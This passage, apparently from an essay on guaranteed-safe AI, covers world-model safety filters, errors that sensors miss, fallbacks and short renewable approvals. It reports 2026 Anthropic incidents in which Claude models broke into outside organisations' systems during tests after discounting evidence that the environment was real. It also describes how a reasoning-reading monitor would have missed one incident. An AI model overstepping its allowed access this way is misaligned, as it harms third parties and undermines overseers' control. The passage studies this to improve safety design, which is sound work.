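The threshold comes from conformal prediction, the method used earlier to put a radius around a pedestrian's predicted position. Here it limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one, but it doesn't limit how often the filter misses a real danger, because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar situations. In a test with a simulated car, the calibrated filter recognised 95 per cent of unsafe states, but only 43 per cent after the team raised the threshold by 0.3. Seo and colleagues do not claim a guarantee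 for the whole filter, and warn that predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes a case where the networks agree with one another but are all wrong. Cao and Bansal added a slippery zone in which a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks' disagreement stayed low, and the car crashed under UNISafe and the other filters they compared. Their own filter measures the difference between each predicted latent state and the one inferred from the next camera image. When this error grows, the filter widens the range of possible states and selects an action based on the worst of them. The error rose as soon as the car entered the zone, early enough for the car to steer around the obstacle. If the obstacle had stood at the edge of the zone, the warning might have come too late, as it did with the brakes.

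The theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the range the filter considers. With typical settings of 5 per cent for each of its two permitted error rates, an adaptation rate of 0.05 and a run of 1,000 steps, the limit is 12 per cent of steps. This limit holds with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. It allows up to 120 steps outside the range, which could all come just before a collision. The theorem also requires the new run to resemble the calibration runs, and it may not if the robot meets a slippery zone that was missing from them.

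These filters also evaluate the latent state instead of the robot's surroundings. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) warns that a certificate for the latent state does not automatically apply to the true system. It compares three filter designs, which add the labels for safe and unsafe examples after the world model's training, during it, or through a separate network.

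### Errors that leave no trace

A monitor can detect an error only if the error changes something the monitor measures. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrated this with a robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. A safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72°C. With only an ordinary camera, the filter failed in 17 of 20 trials, because hot wax may look much like cooler wax. With an added infrared camera, it succeeded every time.

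Accuracy alone would have hidden much of this problem. A classifier labelled 87 per cent of examples correctly from the ordinary images and 97 per cent from the infrared ones. But most examples belonged to one class, so a classifier could score well without recognising many examples of the other. When both classes counted equally, the scores were 63 per cent for the ordinary images and 98 per cent for the infrared ones.

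In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera could show a spill once it had happened but not whether the bottle was full. The camera-only model had put the chance of a spill below 20 per cent for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor on the robot's finger, this happened only once. Kim and colleagues also improved the camera-only robots, for instance by using infrared images during training, but the improved robots were more cautious. Training with infrared images also requires somebody to know in advance that temperature matters.

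For an advanced AI system, people may not know which quantity is missing from the model. A waterworks that measures only pressure and flow will not detect bacteria in the pipes, and a ModelPlex monitor for pressure would correctly show that the pressure complies with the model. The danger is greater if the AI searches for the plans with the highest predicted value, because those may be the ones whose harm the sensors do not detect.

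### The 2026 test-environment incidents

Sometimes a system's data contain evidence that its model of its environment is wrong, and the system continues anyway. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Anthropic's detailed assessment in September added a fourth incident. In all four, the instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the real internet.

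The safety of these tests depended on an assumption about the environment, much as a proof depends on its world model. If the assumption had been true, the attacks would have reached only practice machines. The models received a lot of evidence against it but tended to discount that evidence. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model individual results from the incident without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, and making the evidence clearer short of that made no meaningful difference to what it did. Another model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped, although reruns suggested this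 was partly luck.

Anthropic then tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. New monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught them. But a type of monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it wrongly concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. The monitor would have repeated the model's mistake, just as two reactor shutdown systems can fail together if they are built from the same mistaken requirements.

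A much simpler program could have tested the assumption directly by raising an alarm whenever the test environment contacted a public internet address. It would not have needed to interpret the model's reasoning. Anthropic's later search of 481 million records used such addresses as one of its first signs of internet access. A verified firewall, like the one ARIA's programme considered as a demonstration, could also enforce the assumption by blocking the connection. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

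### Irreversible harm and missing fallbacks

Stopping the tests would have been an easy and safe fallback, but it would have had to happen early, because ending a program doesn't undo a break-in it has already caused. Similarly, shutting down an AI doesn't undo the harm if it has already published dangerous information or released an organism. The first observation that contradicts the world model may be the harm itself, in which case even a perfect monitor would detect the error too late to prevent it.

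Delaying an output gives people and other programs time to examine it before it takes effect. This works for a timetable that starts tomorrow, but is less useful for a controller that must respond within a second. A delay also helps only if somebody can recognise the problem without seeing the output's consequences.

Some tasks have no obvious safe fallback. A car can usually pull over and stop, and Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of aircraft, which can't stop in the air, could fly in separate circles until people intervene. But if an AI balances a national power grid and nobody else can do so, switching it off may cause the blackout that the specification forbids. The Black-Box Simplex theorem would then not apply, because the theorem requires a permanently safe plan before the system starts.

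### Short, renewable deployments

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI have proposed approving an AI system for a short period at a time. A waterworks, for example, might approve its AI for one day. The proof would have to show that the town is safe during that day and that human operators can safely take over at the end of it. The approval would lapse unless people renewed it after comparing the day's observations with the world model. This would prevent a missed alarm from leaving the AI running indefinitely, and engineers could correct the model between periods.

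Suppose the AI's pumping schedule slowly damages a bearing that will fail after 30 days, and inspectors can detect the damage after 10. They can refuse the next renewal and repair the pump in time. But if the first day's schedule bursts a main within an hour, daily renewal makes no difference. Daily renewal also doesn't help if the schedule slowly raises lead levels in the tap water and nobody tests for lead, because every renewal will look justified.

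The renewal check also needs evidence that doesn't depend on the AI's own account. The test runs in the Anthropic incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Hourly renewal based on a network check could have ended each run within an hour of its first outside connection, while renewal based on the model's reasoning might have let the most serious run continue to the end.

Refusing renewal must also remain a practical option. If the waterworks dismisses its operators because the AI has run well for five years, the proof that they can take over no longer applies, and people will be under pressure to renew even when the observations look wrong. The waterworks could keep the fallback available by having its operators run the pumps without the AI one day a month. This would cost money and reduce efficiency somewhat, but it would show whether the operators can still do the job before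 an emergency requires it.
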